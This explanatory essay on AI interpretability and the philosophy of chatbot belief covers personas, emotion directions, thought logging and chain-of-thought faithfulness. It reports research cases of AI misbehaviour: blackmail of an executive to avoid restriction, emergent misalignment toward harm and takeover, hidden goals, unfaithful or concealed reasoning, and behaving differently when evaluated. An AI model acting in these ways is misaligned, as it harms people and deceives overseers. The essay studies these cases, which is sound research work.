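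Other readouts are harder to explain as words Claude is preparing to say. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then wrote the opposite choice into its reply. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" became prominent in the readout, far more than in the original model. Claude still argued for the inserted choice in 88% of cases, so "BUT" usually wasn't the start of an objection it was about to make.

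When Anthropic's researchers told Claude not to think of something while it copied a sentence, the concept nearly always appeared in its J-space anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the original model. Anthropic writes that Claude seems to notice when its control fails. But Claude failed almost every time, so "damn" could be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure. Telling the two apart would require trials in which the suppression worked.

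The words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared at the start of Claude's turn when it was playing another character, but not when it was answering as itself. Gurnee and colleagues think the model is marking its reply as a departure from how it would normally speak. The model might instead be recognising that the text is fiction, which is true whoever is speaking. Researchers could test this by training the same base model to be a different character by default, then asking it to play Claude and seeing whether "fictional" appears.

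## The Assistant character: whose beliefs and goals are they?

The claim that training gives Claude's J-space the Assistant's point of view can be true only if the Assistant is capable of having a point of view, and it is not obvious that it is.

Suppose two websites use the same language model to answer questions about a museum. Each site's owner places text, called a system prompt, before every conversation. The first site's prompt lists the museum as open on Mondays, while the second's is out of date and lists it as closed. When visitors ask about Monday, the model offers tickets on the first site and recommends Tuesday on the second. It isn't lying or acting on either site, and each answer fits the rest of its conversation. Smolin and Wilder's method would presumably infer a degree of belief close to 1 from the first conversation and close to 0 from the second. Yet the weights are identical,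 and one computer may be producing both answers in the same second.

### Who believes that the museum is open?

When people say things like "Claude believes that Paris is in France", it is natural to attribute the belief to the weights, because almost any prompt on the subject produces the same answer. In the museum example, though, the weights supply only a tendency to go along with the system prompt. That tendency is the same on both sites, so it can't be the belief on either.

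The activations do differ, so we might attribute the belief to the running process, meaning the computation on a particular machine. The belief could then belong to a different process partway through a chat without the visitor noticing, because companies usually spread their traffic over many machines and a visitor's second question may go to a different one from the first.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues instead that we talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory thread of one conversation. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, which lets him describe them without first deciding whether they have minds. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account mostly describes mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what concerns experience. That is a fair description, but the museum puzzle is about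 belief, and the mechanics are enough to rule out some answers to it.

The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers all over the world implement the cart, yet the shopper has one cart that persists from page to page. A conversation could likewise be a single thing, even if many computers run it.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar position from interpretationism. They hold that each conversation with a model is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, and that much of the confusion comes from looking for one set of beliefs for the whole model. The museum puzzle then disappears, since two agents can disagree. They also insist that these beliefs are real, because beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour requires them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology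 requires them. On their interpretationist view, a conversation can be an agent even though it has no fixed location in the hardware.

A fourth candidate is the character, here the museum's polite helper. Usually there is one character per conversation, so it makes no difference which candidate we choose. But suppose a visitor asks the helper to speak as a medieval monk who is certain that the sun goes round the earth. The conversation now contains two opinions about astronomy. Goldstein and Lederman could say that one agent is acting, since the helper speaks before the monk does and returns as soon as the visitor asks. We would lack that evidence if the system prompt had set up the monk from the start and nobody ever asked for anything else.

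The last option is that nothing has the belief. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a fiction that its users take part in. "The helper thinks the museum is open" would then be true only in the way that "Frodo wants to destroy the Ring" is. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that a chatbot, unlike Frodo, responds to our specific words. This doesn't settle the matter, because a fictionalist can agree that something responds to the visitor and say that it is the computer, just as it is Tolkien's book, not Frodo, that moves us.

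### Simulators and role-play

The idea that a model produces characters predates most of today's chatbots. People with incompatible opinions wrote the text that language models learn from, so no single set of opinions would predict it well. Andreas (2022, *Language Models as Agent Models*) argues that a model instead infers from the text so far what sort of agent probably wrote it, and uses that agent's likely beliefs and goals to predict the next word. On this view, the beliefs are those of a hypothetical author, who changes with the prompt.

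*Simulators*, a widely read 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters it simulates to things that happen under those laws. On that comparison, asking what the model wants is a mistake, like asking what gravity wants, though some of the characters may have goals.

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can use ordinary words such as "thinks" and "deceives" for the role without crediting the network with human characteristics it lacks. In one example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. The character has an object in mind from the start, but nothing in the network need have determined which one. If the user has the final answer generated again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits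 its earlier replies.

Experiments could test that gap between character and network. One could use the J-lens to look for the hidden object at the beginning of the game, then swap it for another and see whether the later answers change. If they did, the network would contain something that corresponds to the character's secret.

### The persona selection model

The fullest recent version of the idea is in *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic. They do not claim the idea is new, but they collect the evidence. According to their model, a network learning to predict text in pre-training learns to simulate a great many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training, which rewards good answers, then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. To predict what the finished chatbot will do, we should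 therefore mostly ask what the Assistant is like.

The most striking evidence offered for the persona selection model is about how training generalises. Betley and others trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming, a result known as emergent misalignment. The persona selection model's explanation is that a character who would slip a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, and would therefore show malice in other conversations too.

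A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. When researchers kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, the broad misalignment did not appear. The training outputs were essentially the same, so the difference must come from what they implied in context.

One way to make this precise is to treat training as evidence about who is speaking. If only two characters are possible, a malicious programmer and a careless one, the odds of malice after *n* examples are

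odds after = odds before × (*p*ₘ / *p*꜀)ⁿ

where *p*ₘ and *p*꜀ are the chances that the malicious and the careless programmer would give such an answer. Suppose there is one malicious programmer for every thousand careless ones, and that they leave a hole in 50% and 10% of their answers respectively. Each example multiplies the odds by 5, and after only five examples they are about 3 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for insecure code, both programmers would supply it equally often, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at one in a thousand.

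Critics have objected that this explanation was fitted to a result already known. If the misalignment had not spread, people could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers and counted that as a success for the theory too. The formula is a partial answer, because with thousands of examples it hardly matters how rare malice was to begin with. But it matters a great deal how much more often malicious programmers make these mistakes than careless ones, and nobody has measured that ratio. If both made them equally often, the misalignment should not have spread. Marks and colleagues also think it too strong to say that training works exactly like this.

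Another result leaves less room for such stories, because it would have been hard to claim the opposite result as support. After training on archaic bird names, a model answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38.

Researchers have also looked inside models for the personas. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o in ways that produced emergent misalignment, then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active. Turning up the most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the model misbehave more, and turning it down made it misbehave less. The same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have strengthened a state that the model already used for such characters.

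Lu and colleagues found a direction they call the Assistant Axis, with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful professionals. When they pushed a model the other way, it seemed to stop identifying as an AI assistant. The axis also exists in the model before post-training, where it appears to represent people who resemble the Assistant. We should expect this if post-training picks out a character from an existing range. But Marks and colleagues warn that states left over from pre-training may be easier for people to interpret, in which case researchers will find a disproportionate number of them.

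The evidence from everyday behaviour is weaker. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of a thought for Claude Opus 4 and stopped just before the name of its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", the stock goal of evil AIs in stories about AI takeover. Training surely never rewarded any of this, but a system that had learned common phrases and had no stable character would also produce it.

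Chatbots also make unhuman mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it does. On their account, the network is simulating a competent Assistant but lacks the knowledge to do it accurately. That may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since it counts humanlike behaviour as evidence for the character and attributes unhuman behaviour to the network's limitations. It would help to predict which mistakes will come from the character and which from those limitations.

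### Is there anyone behind the character?

Even if the Assistant has goals, something else in the system might too. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this.

At one extreme, the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction that AI researchers like to draw wearing a smiling mask. On this view, it is an agent with strange aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system, or a neutral engine that runs a simulation. The Assistant is a person inside the simulation, and all the goals are the Assistant's.

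The router, a mechanism that switches between personas, is an intermediate case. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking. The network might learn to switch to another persona whenever the user seems bored. No persona would aim to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would act as if it had that aim.

Marks and colleagues give a similar example about honesty. A network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its makers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know, for that one subject. The user would be misled either way, but in the second case no character asserts anything it disbelieves, so a lie detector that looks for a mismatch between belief and assertion might well find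 nothing.

A persona could also be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet, or a plot could be shaping what the Assistant does. In a story about a helpful machine that gradually becomes corrupt, the Assistant wouldn't intend this change, and studying its character at the beginning wouldn't reveal how the story ends.

One experiment bears on these views, though it doesn't decide between them. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means working out the chance of rolling 7 with two dice, a kind of task Claude tends to choose. Tails means calculating how to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just as the coin lands, and the model continues the *user's* words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 versions pairing five liked tasks with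 five disliked ones, with the liked task on heads in half of them. Before post-training, the same network usually gave both outcomes about the same probability.

A pure simulator should predict fair coin flips whatever the Assistant would like, so the bias toward the Assistant's preferred outcome means the strictest operating-system view is probably wrong. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view allows, or it may expect stories to go well for the Assistant, as the narrative view allows. Marks and colleagues also suggest "persona leakage", in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the network writes, including other characters' lines.

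The coin toss result might simply reflect that post-training makes text about mass poisoning less probable everywhere, since "tails" leads towards such a passage. Given the heading of a recipe for anthrax, with no conversation around it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. Repeating the coin toss with two harmless tasks, one of which Claude finds tedious, would show whether its preferences have any effect beyond this general avoidance of harmful text.

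Leakage makes it harder to credit beliefs and goals to characters, because if some of the Assistant's preferences turn up in the user's lines, it is unclear where the Assistant stops. The character can also break down altogether, as when some chatbots are asked to repeat a word many times and eventually produce what looks like random text from their training data. Nobody would attribute that text to the Assistant. A conversation has clearer boundaries than a character, since we can always tell which words are in it, but the software sets those boundaries, and they don't guarantee that the conversation has a single psychology.

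Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that it matters for AI risk whether models only tend to role-play deceptive agents or are deceptive agents. The immediate harm may be the same, since a blackmail letter is just as effective when a model writes it in character. But a model that is only playing a role should drop the character's aims when the context changes, while a deceptive agent would keep pursuing its own.

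### Whose desperation is it?

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, offer a way to ask this question about particular internal states. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. After removing patterns that also varied in neutral text, they had one direction in the model's activation space for each emotion.

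These directions come from stories about invented people, but they also influence the Assistant. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while Claude read an activity's name raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would now choose that activity about 77% of the time with "blissful" strengthened and about 15% with "hostile".

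To find out whose emotion the directions track, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's mood differs from the mood of a suitable reply. In one, the user has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing. The readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with the readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The readings at the colon correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply (0.87) than the readings at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The directions therefore seem to track the user's emotion during the user's turn and the Assistant's during its own.

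They then generated dialogues in which the human's and the AI's emotions were chosen separately. The direction for the current speaker's emotion was nearly the same whether the human or the AI was speaking. The other party's emotion had its own direction, almost at right angles to the first, which was also nearly the same in both cases. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. Much as Othello-GPT represented pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, Claude seems to represent emotions as belonging to "the speaker" or "the other one", with no special place for the Assistant.

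So nothing about such a state, taken by itself, makes it the Assistant's. It depends on whose turn it is.

A person's mood can last even while they talk about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similar lasting state by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or discussed neutral subjects. On new dialogues, the probe picked the correct one of 15 emotions 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But the ordinary text that activated it most had little to do with emotion, and the researchers suspect the probe had learned quirks of its training data. If the Assistant has a lasting mood, the network may reconstruct it when needed by attending to earlier parts of the conversation. That would fit Chalmers's view, since the mood would be spread along the thread rather than held throughout by a single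 activation.

The hardest case is a version of the blackmail test, run on an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the email assistant is called Alex and the executive is called Kyle. The "desperate" direction became strongly active when the model read Kyle's email begging a colleague to keep the affair private. It was active again when Alex noted that Kyle would restrict it in seven minutes and decided to use what it knew about the affair. In one scenario, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs without intervention. Across the evaluation, strengthening "desperate" made blackmail substantially more common, and strengthening "calm" made it much rarer.

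When the model reads Kyle's email, the obvious interpretation is that its internal state represents Kyle as desperate. The email is already written, so the state plays no part in producing it. When the model writes Alex's reasoning, we could likewise say that the state represents Alex as desperate. A novelist may be cheerful while she imagines her heroine's despair and uses it to decide what the heroine does next.

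But the novelist has moods of her own, which affect things like how long she works. If the network has nothing comparable, then its representation of Alex's desperation is the only thing that makes Alex act desperately. Someone who defines mental states by what they do could reasonably say that Alex's desperation and the model's representation of it are the same state. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" in roughly this sense, without claiming that anyone feels them. So the answer depends partly on whether the network is a shoggoth with aims of its own, which would make it much more like the novelist.

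This view has the awkward implication that if Alex has functional emotions, so does a jealous colleague in a one-paragraph story, as long as the model is writing the story and similar states shape what the colleague does. The colleague never answers anyone or uses a tool, and he appears in only four sentences. These differences of degree would mean he has functional emotions only to a very slight extent, but they wouldn't rule out his having them.

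The steering results also allow another explanation. The researchers applied the directions throughout the test, so the "desperate" direction may have led the model to expect a more desperate story, in which blackmail is a likely turn. To test this, they could strengthen the direction only while the model reads the emails in one set of runs, and only while Alex is reasoning in another. If blackmail rose just as much when the direction was strengthened only during the emails, it would be a mistake to explain the rise by Alex's state of mind.

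### Descriptions that make themselves true

Descriptions of AI become training data for later models and can change how those models behave. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. Hua and colleagues trained another model on documents which said that it adds type hints (notes about the kind of data a program handles) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

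Tice and colleagues showed a similar effect on character. The finished assistant behaved worse when they increased the share of text about badly behaved AIs in the model's pre-training data, and better when they added more text about well-behaved ones. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data. They regard Anthropic's document on Claude's intended character partly as an attempt to create a new kind of role for Claude.

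The persona selection model predicts these results, which supports it, but they also complicate the evidence for it. Essays that describe chatbots as characters are now part of the text that new chatbots learn from. If a later Assistant behaves more like a character, the theory may be right about how networks learn, or the network may have learned the behaviour from those essays. Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing such essays from a small model's training data and repeating the experiments on it.

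An Assistant's statements about its own nature are even weaker evidence. *The Artificial Self* observes that researchers sometimes provoke hostility in an AI by telling it that a newer model is about to replace its weights, as if that were death. But AIs can also identify with a persona or a whole family of models, in which case the replacement need not look like death. If the training text about chatbots mostly treats each conversation as a separate agent, a chatbot might well describe itself that way, and so agree with Chalmers for reasons unrelated to whether he is right.

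Descriptions of the Assistant could change how much its conversations have in common, though no description could make one set of weights believe both that the museum is open and that it is closed. Suppose that two copies of a network are trained on documents that describe the Assistant, for one copy as a single conversation and for the other as everything its weights produce. Researchers could then offer each copy the chance to end its current conversation in order to help a user in another one. If the copies chose differently, the documents would have changed what each one acts to preserve, as well as what it says about itself.

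## A proposal to log a model's thoughts: working without settled definitions

Someone who runs a museum's chatbot may only want a record of what the chatbot takes to be true and what it is trying to do, and may not mind whether its opinion about Mondays belongs to the network, the conversation or the character. Chalmers proposes building systems that would keep such a record for any AI. A "thought logging" system would take in the facts about a network's computation and relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the network's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. He calls the wider project of explaining AI systems by their attitudes to whole claims "propositional interpretability" and expects it to take decades.

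The task resembles the one Lewis posed about Karl. Lewis admitted that nobody could carry it out, because nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Researchers already have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, but they lack a theory for deriving the right log entries from them.

### What an entry must contain

A list of active concepts would be much easier to produce, but a list containing *kill* and *humans* couldn't show whether the model was representing an order to kill humans or a prohibition against it. In Chalmers's sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and adopts the goal of making that move. Each entry gives a whole claim and the program's attitude to it.

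The following invented log is for a programming agent that has run out of disk space. Its instructions forbid it to delete the backups.

| Step | Attitude | Strength | Claim | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgement | 0.99 | The disk is full | An error message |
| 2 | Goal | Strong | The disk has free space | The user's request |
| 3 | Supposition | – | I delete the backups | – |
| 4 | Judgement | 0.95 | If I delete the backups, the disk will have free space | Step 3 |
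| 5 | Judgement | 0.98 | My instructions forbid deleting the backups | The system prompt |
| 6 | Goal | Very strong | I do not delete the backups | Step 5 |
| 7 | Intention | – | I compress the old reports | Steps 2 and 6 |

The concepts *delete* and *backups* are active from step 3 to step 6, but they would also be active in an agent about to delete the files. Even the complete claim at step 3 could be active in a disobedient agent that was trying to make it true, whereas this agent only supposes the claim is true in order to work out what would follow.

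The first four columns roughly follow a format Lewis suggested for Karl: a time, an attitude, a degree, and a sentence that expresses the claim in its context. The context matters because "I" and "the backups" would refer to different things in another conversation. The system therefore also needs facts about the agent's surroundings. "The backups" are whichever files the agent's tools can reach, and the weights don't determine which files those are. The last column is an extension Chalmers calls reason logging. He would also like logs to record the mechanism behind each attitude where researchers know it.

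No log could be complete. Anyone who believes that the disk is full arguably also believes that the disk is full or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could follow the "or", so the list of beliefs would never end. Chalmers suggests logging only the active or most significant attitudes, or letting people search for the ones they care about. But most rankings by significance would put a goal that affects the agent's behaviour once a year near the bottom, and safety researchers would very much like to know about such a goal.

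### Filling the log from activations

Chalmers compares existing methods by how they determine a state's content. Some rely on information (what the state correlates with) and others on use (what the state causes). He thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use handles these better but often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories of content now combine the two.

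Experiments on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris show how relying on use alone can go wrong. Meng and colleagues found a middle layer that was crucial to one model's answer "Paris", and retrained it to produce "Rome". The edited model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if its belief had changed. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Anyone who read "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in a log would have expected that continuation.

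Probes rely mainly on the information in a model's activations. They can supply whole claims. For example, Belinda Li and colleagues used a model's activations to read whether the key in a short story was in the chest. But each claim normally needs its own probe, so the researcher has to think of the claim beforehand.

Feng and colleagues partly avoided this by building claims out of pieces. One probe finds names in the activations, another finds countries, and a third matches each name to its country. The third works because concepts that belong together have similar values in a particular part of the model's activation space. If a text mentions Greg, Anna, Italy and Peru, the method can recover that Greg lives in Italy rather than Peru. With 100 names and 50 countries, it covers 5,000 possible claims without a separate probe for each, though somebody still had to choose the relation "lives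 in".

The more basic problem is that training a probe requires examples with known answers. Researchers know whether the key is in the chest because they wrote the story. To train a probe for goals, they would need many cases in which they already knew the model's goal, but the log was supposed to be how they found that out. Chalmers therefore doubts that probes will extend easily beyond attitudes that resemble belief.

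Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to choose the concepts in advance, so they suit an open-ended log better. Running one alongside a model would give a list of active latents for every token. The list would have gaps. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, only about half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own latents. Some items on the list also wouldn't be concepts. One latent was active when Claude was being sycophantic, but logging it as "Goal: I flatter the user" would be a guess, because a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery or even having the concept.

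An autoencoder can't have a separate latent for every claim either, because there are far too many. Chalmers suggests combining its latents with a method like that of Feng and colleagues, to find out which concepts belong together. Researchers would need to match attitudes to claims in the same way. Suppose they found one latent for goals and another for suppositions. In the log above, both might be active while the model was representing "I delete the backups" and "The disk has free space", and it would matter a great deal whether deleting the backups was the goal or the supposition.

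### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and the text they have written becomes part of the input for the next step. This text is convenient for logging because it is already in sentences. Some sentences name an attitude, as in "I should check the file first" or "this is probably a rounding error".

Chalmers sees three limitations. The text can be *unfaithful*, meaning it gives a false account of how the model reached its answer. It can also leave out attitudes that mattered. Finally, it is most useful for models that reason by writing, since the commentary other models produce on request plays no part in producing their answers.

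His evidence of unfaithfulness is a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues. In one version, they gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and wrote plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern.

Models trained specifically to reason in writing have the same problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions, and these models often followed a hint without mentioning it. Other work that year found that when a problem was too hard for a model to solve without writing out the steps, the written reasoning tended to reveal more about how it reached the answer. But researchers at OpenAI found that penalising a model for suspicious-looking reasoning could teach it to keep misbehaving and leave its intentions out of the text.

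The 2026 experiments described earlier also gave mixed evidence. Claude did a short sum while copying an unrelated sentence, so a model can take at least a few steps without writing any of them down. But writing out its working protected Claude's performance on school mathematics when researchers suppressed its J-space, and the probabilities that models gave for a case depended heavily on the reasoning they had just written. So the written reasoning often contributes to the answer, even when it leaves out some of the steps.

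These questions need separate tests, because a model could use the steps it writes and still leave out something else that affected its answer. To find out whether a model uses a written step, researchers can change the step, for example from "12 × 7 = 84" to "12 × 7 = 74", and see whether the final answer changes accordingly. To find out whether the text leaves something out, they can change something else, such as a hint in the question, and see whether the text mentions it when the answer changes.

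Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful only if the result it gives for each stage closely matches the model's activations at that stage. If a model adds two numbers correctly and then describes the method taught in schools, its description may meet the first standard but not the second. A thought log would have to meet something like the second, because it could list attitudes that would lead to the right action but that the model didn't have.

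### Attitudes that don't require a mind

Even with a perfect method, people would still argue over whether the log's entries were real beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by having the log record "generalised propositional attitudes", a category he doesn't restrict to systems with minds. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. The category also includes states that aren't built like sentences, such as a mouse's neural map of its surroundings, as long as they represent the world as being a certain way.

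This approach is attractive because it lets researchers get on with predicting and explaining what a system does. Chalmers expects these attitudes to obey at least one familiar principle, that a system with a goal will do what its model of the world implies will achieve that goal. There would be little point in logging goals without some such link to action.

But a category that includes thermostats can't replace "belief" for every purpose. The usual definition of lying, for instance, refers to belief, so if a log showed that a model's answer didn't match its picture of the world, somebody would still have to argue that this was close enough to lying. Chalmers leaves the question of whether models have genuine mental states to a separate project. He suspects that the question is partly verbal, since there are several notions close to belief and a system could satisfy some but not others.

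### Marking the word

Another approach is to add a prefix to the ordinary word. Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted, on a suitable scheme, as the behaviour of something with that belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so representationalists can use it too. The term is practical in conversation because it lets people discuss what a model quasi-believes without debating whether models can have beliefs. For example, a programmer may need to know whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, because the answer affects which functions it will call.

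A model's quasi-beliefs might not match the entries in its thought log, because quasi-beliefs are defined only by behaviour. The model that sent every lorry away from the bridge would have quasi-believed that the bridge was unsafe, even if its log, like the probe, indicated that it was safe.

Congdon objects that the term covers too much, because ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. The difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel to him like a matter of degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide which beliefs are real. One could reply that ELIZA did almost nothing with the answers, so a suitable scheme of interpretation wouldn't attribute curiosity to it, but this reply depends heavily on what counts as suitable.

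In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. On his view, to be an extravert is just to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever brain structure is responsible. Likewise, a belief is a pattern of dispositions to act, to draw conclusions and to have certain experiences, such as surprise. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, and he doesn't expect agreement on this soon, so he defines a separate term, "belief*", by the other dispositions alone.

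A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

- consistently says so, or something equivalent, when asked
- often brings the fact in when it is relevant to something else
- rarely denies it or claims not to know
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter
- keeps doing all this until it gets evidence against it

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He took this sort of inconsistency to show that the model had no belief* on the subject, though he thought language models probably did have a belief* about Paris. The conditions for having a belief* are deliberately vague, and he recommends asking only whether an attribution is good enough for the purpose at hand.

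Schwitzgebel also predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk. If someone secretly moves the pills that a nursing robot fetches every evening, and the robot goes to the old drawer, people will say that it thinks the pills are there. Eventually they will mean this literally. Schwitzgebel finds this forgivable, but people would then need another word for asking whether the robot has an inner life. The meaning of "quasi-belief" could shift the other way. The term is meant to leave open whether models have genuine beliefs, but "quasi" sounds like "not really", so a reader could easily take it as a claim that they don't.

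*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that we may not need a mark. It argues that the ordinary practice of attributing mental states gives us some, though not conclusive, reason to credit language models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, because we can understand these in undemanding terms. It recommends much more caution about consciousness. Schwitzgebel would disagree about belief, since he thinks experience is part of it, and a system without experience would at best be a borderline case of believing.

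### Defining a state by a test

Researchers can also tie a psychological word to an experiment and use the result to decide whether the word applies. Williams and colleagues describe how this happened with introspection. Early studies measured only the accuracy of models' statements about themselves. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model can be accurate without looking inward, because its training data contain a lot about systems like itself. Binder, working with Long and others, then led work proposing a stricter test, in which a model has privileged access to itself if it predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs.

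With a definition like this, two laboratories can disagree about a result rather than the meaning of a word, and a third can repeat the experiment. But any fault in the test is also a fault in the definition. The first model might do better only because the second learned poorly, and the definition would still credit the first with "privileged access".

Tests can also combine abilities that we would want to distinguish. In the experiments where researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked about it, a model could succeed by detecting that something was unusual or by having direct access to *which* concept it was. The word "introspection" had covered both abilities. Williams and colleagues report that Lederman and Mahowald drew this distinction in 2026 and argued that the original results established only the first ability.

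A definition with several parts, like the four standards of Herrmann and Levinstein, is harder to satisfy by accident, but it again leaves unclear what to call a state that meets only three of them.

### Dropping the words

The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland think we should replace this vocabulary even when we describe people. Their view, eliminativism, treats "belief" and "desire" as terms in an old theory of behaviour. If the theory turns out to be bad, science should give them up, as chemists gave up phlogiston. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that the theory was doing badly, because it had hardly changed since ancient Greece and explained almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness.

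The case is arguably stronger for language models, because their structure and history differ from those of the creatures the words were made for. Researchers went wrong when they applied the obvious human categories to the discs in Othello-GPT, and we could certainly make the same mistake about an intention. The "rabbit" state in Claude's couplet had some properties of an intention and lacked others, and we might describe it better with a new term than by arguing over the old one.

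In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the milder advice that we repeatedly remind ourselves how these systems actually work, because we easily see them as more human than they are when we use words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks". Keeping the mechanism in mind is simple for a single prompt, but harder for an agent that has been working on a program for six hours, because the mechanical description would run to billions of numbers.

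That is also the main difficulty for eliminativism. Chalmers agrees that the familiar terms are crude and expects researchers to design better ones as they go, but he thinks any successor will include something like goals and models of the world. An explanation in terms of weights and activations might predict everything an agent does, but people couldn't follow it, and it would miss what different cases have in common. For example, two agents might both leave the backups alone because their instructions protect them, even though their activations have nothing obvious in common. The Churchlands could at least look to neuroscience for new terms, while most of the candidates for language models so far are features found by autoencoders.

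### Descriptions for a purpose

Williams and colleagues think researchers should worry less about finding the one correct description of a model. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. One researcher can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step when explaining how a network of neurons works, and another can explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. On this view, one way of dividing up a language model might be best for controlling its output and another for detecting deception. It would then be less of a problem that autoencoders of different sizes give different lists.

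Much of science works this way, and the approach lets people make progress now. But it helps little when two descriptions serve the *same* purpose and conflict. If one log lists "Goal: I help the user" and another lists "Goal: I get a high rating", both may predict the agent's behaviour well until helping the user would lower the rating. Safety researchers need to know before then which goal the agent has.

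Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a partial remedy. They hold that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can extract, so a description has to match the network's internal steps and not merely be convenient. A researcher could still choose the level of detail to suit the task, while requiring that each step at that level correspond to something in the network. In the example, the two goals should depend on different information, so changing the model's estimate of the rating but not its estimate of the user's interests should affect only one of them.

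### Philosophers in the laboratory

Choosing between these approaches is partly a philosophical question, and Williams and colleagues want interpretability researchers and philosophers to work on it together. Besides introspection, their main example is research on truth probes, in which Marks and Tegmark's experiments responded to criticisms from Levinstein and Herrmann. Those two philosophers had run experiments of their own, which shows that philosophical work can be empirical.

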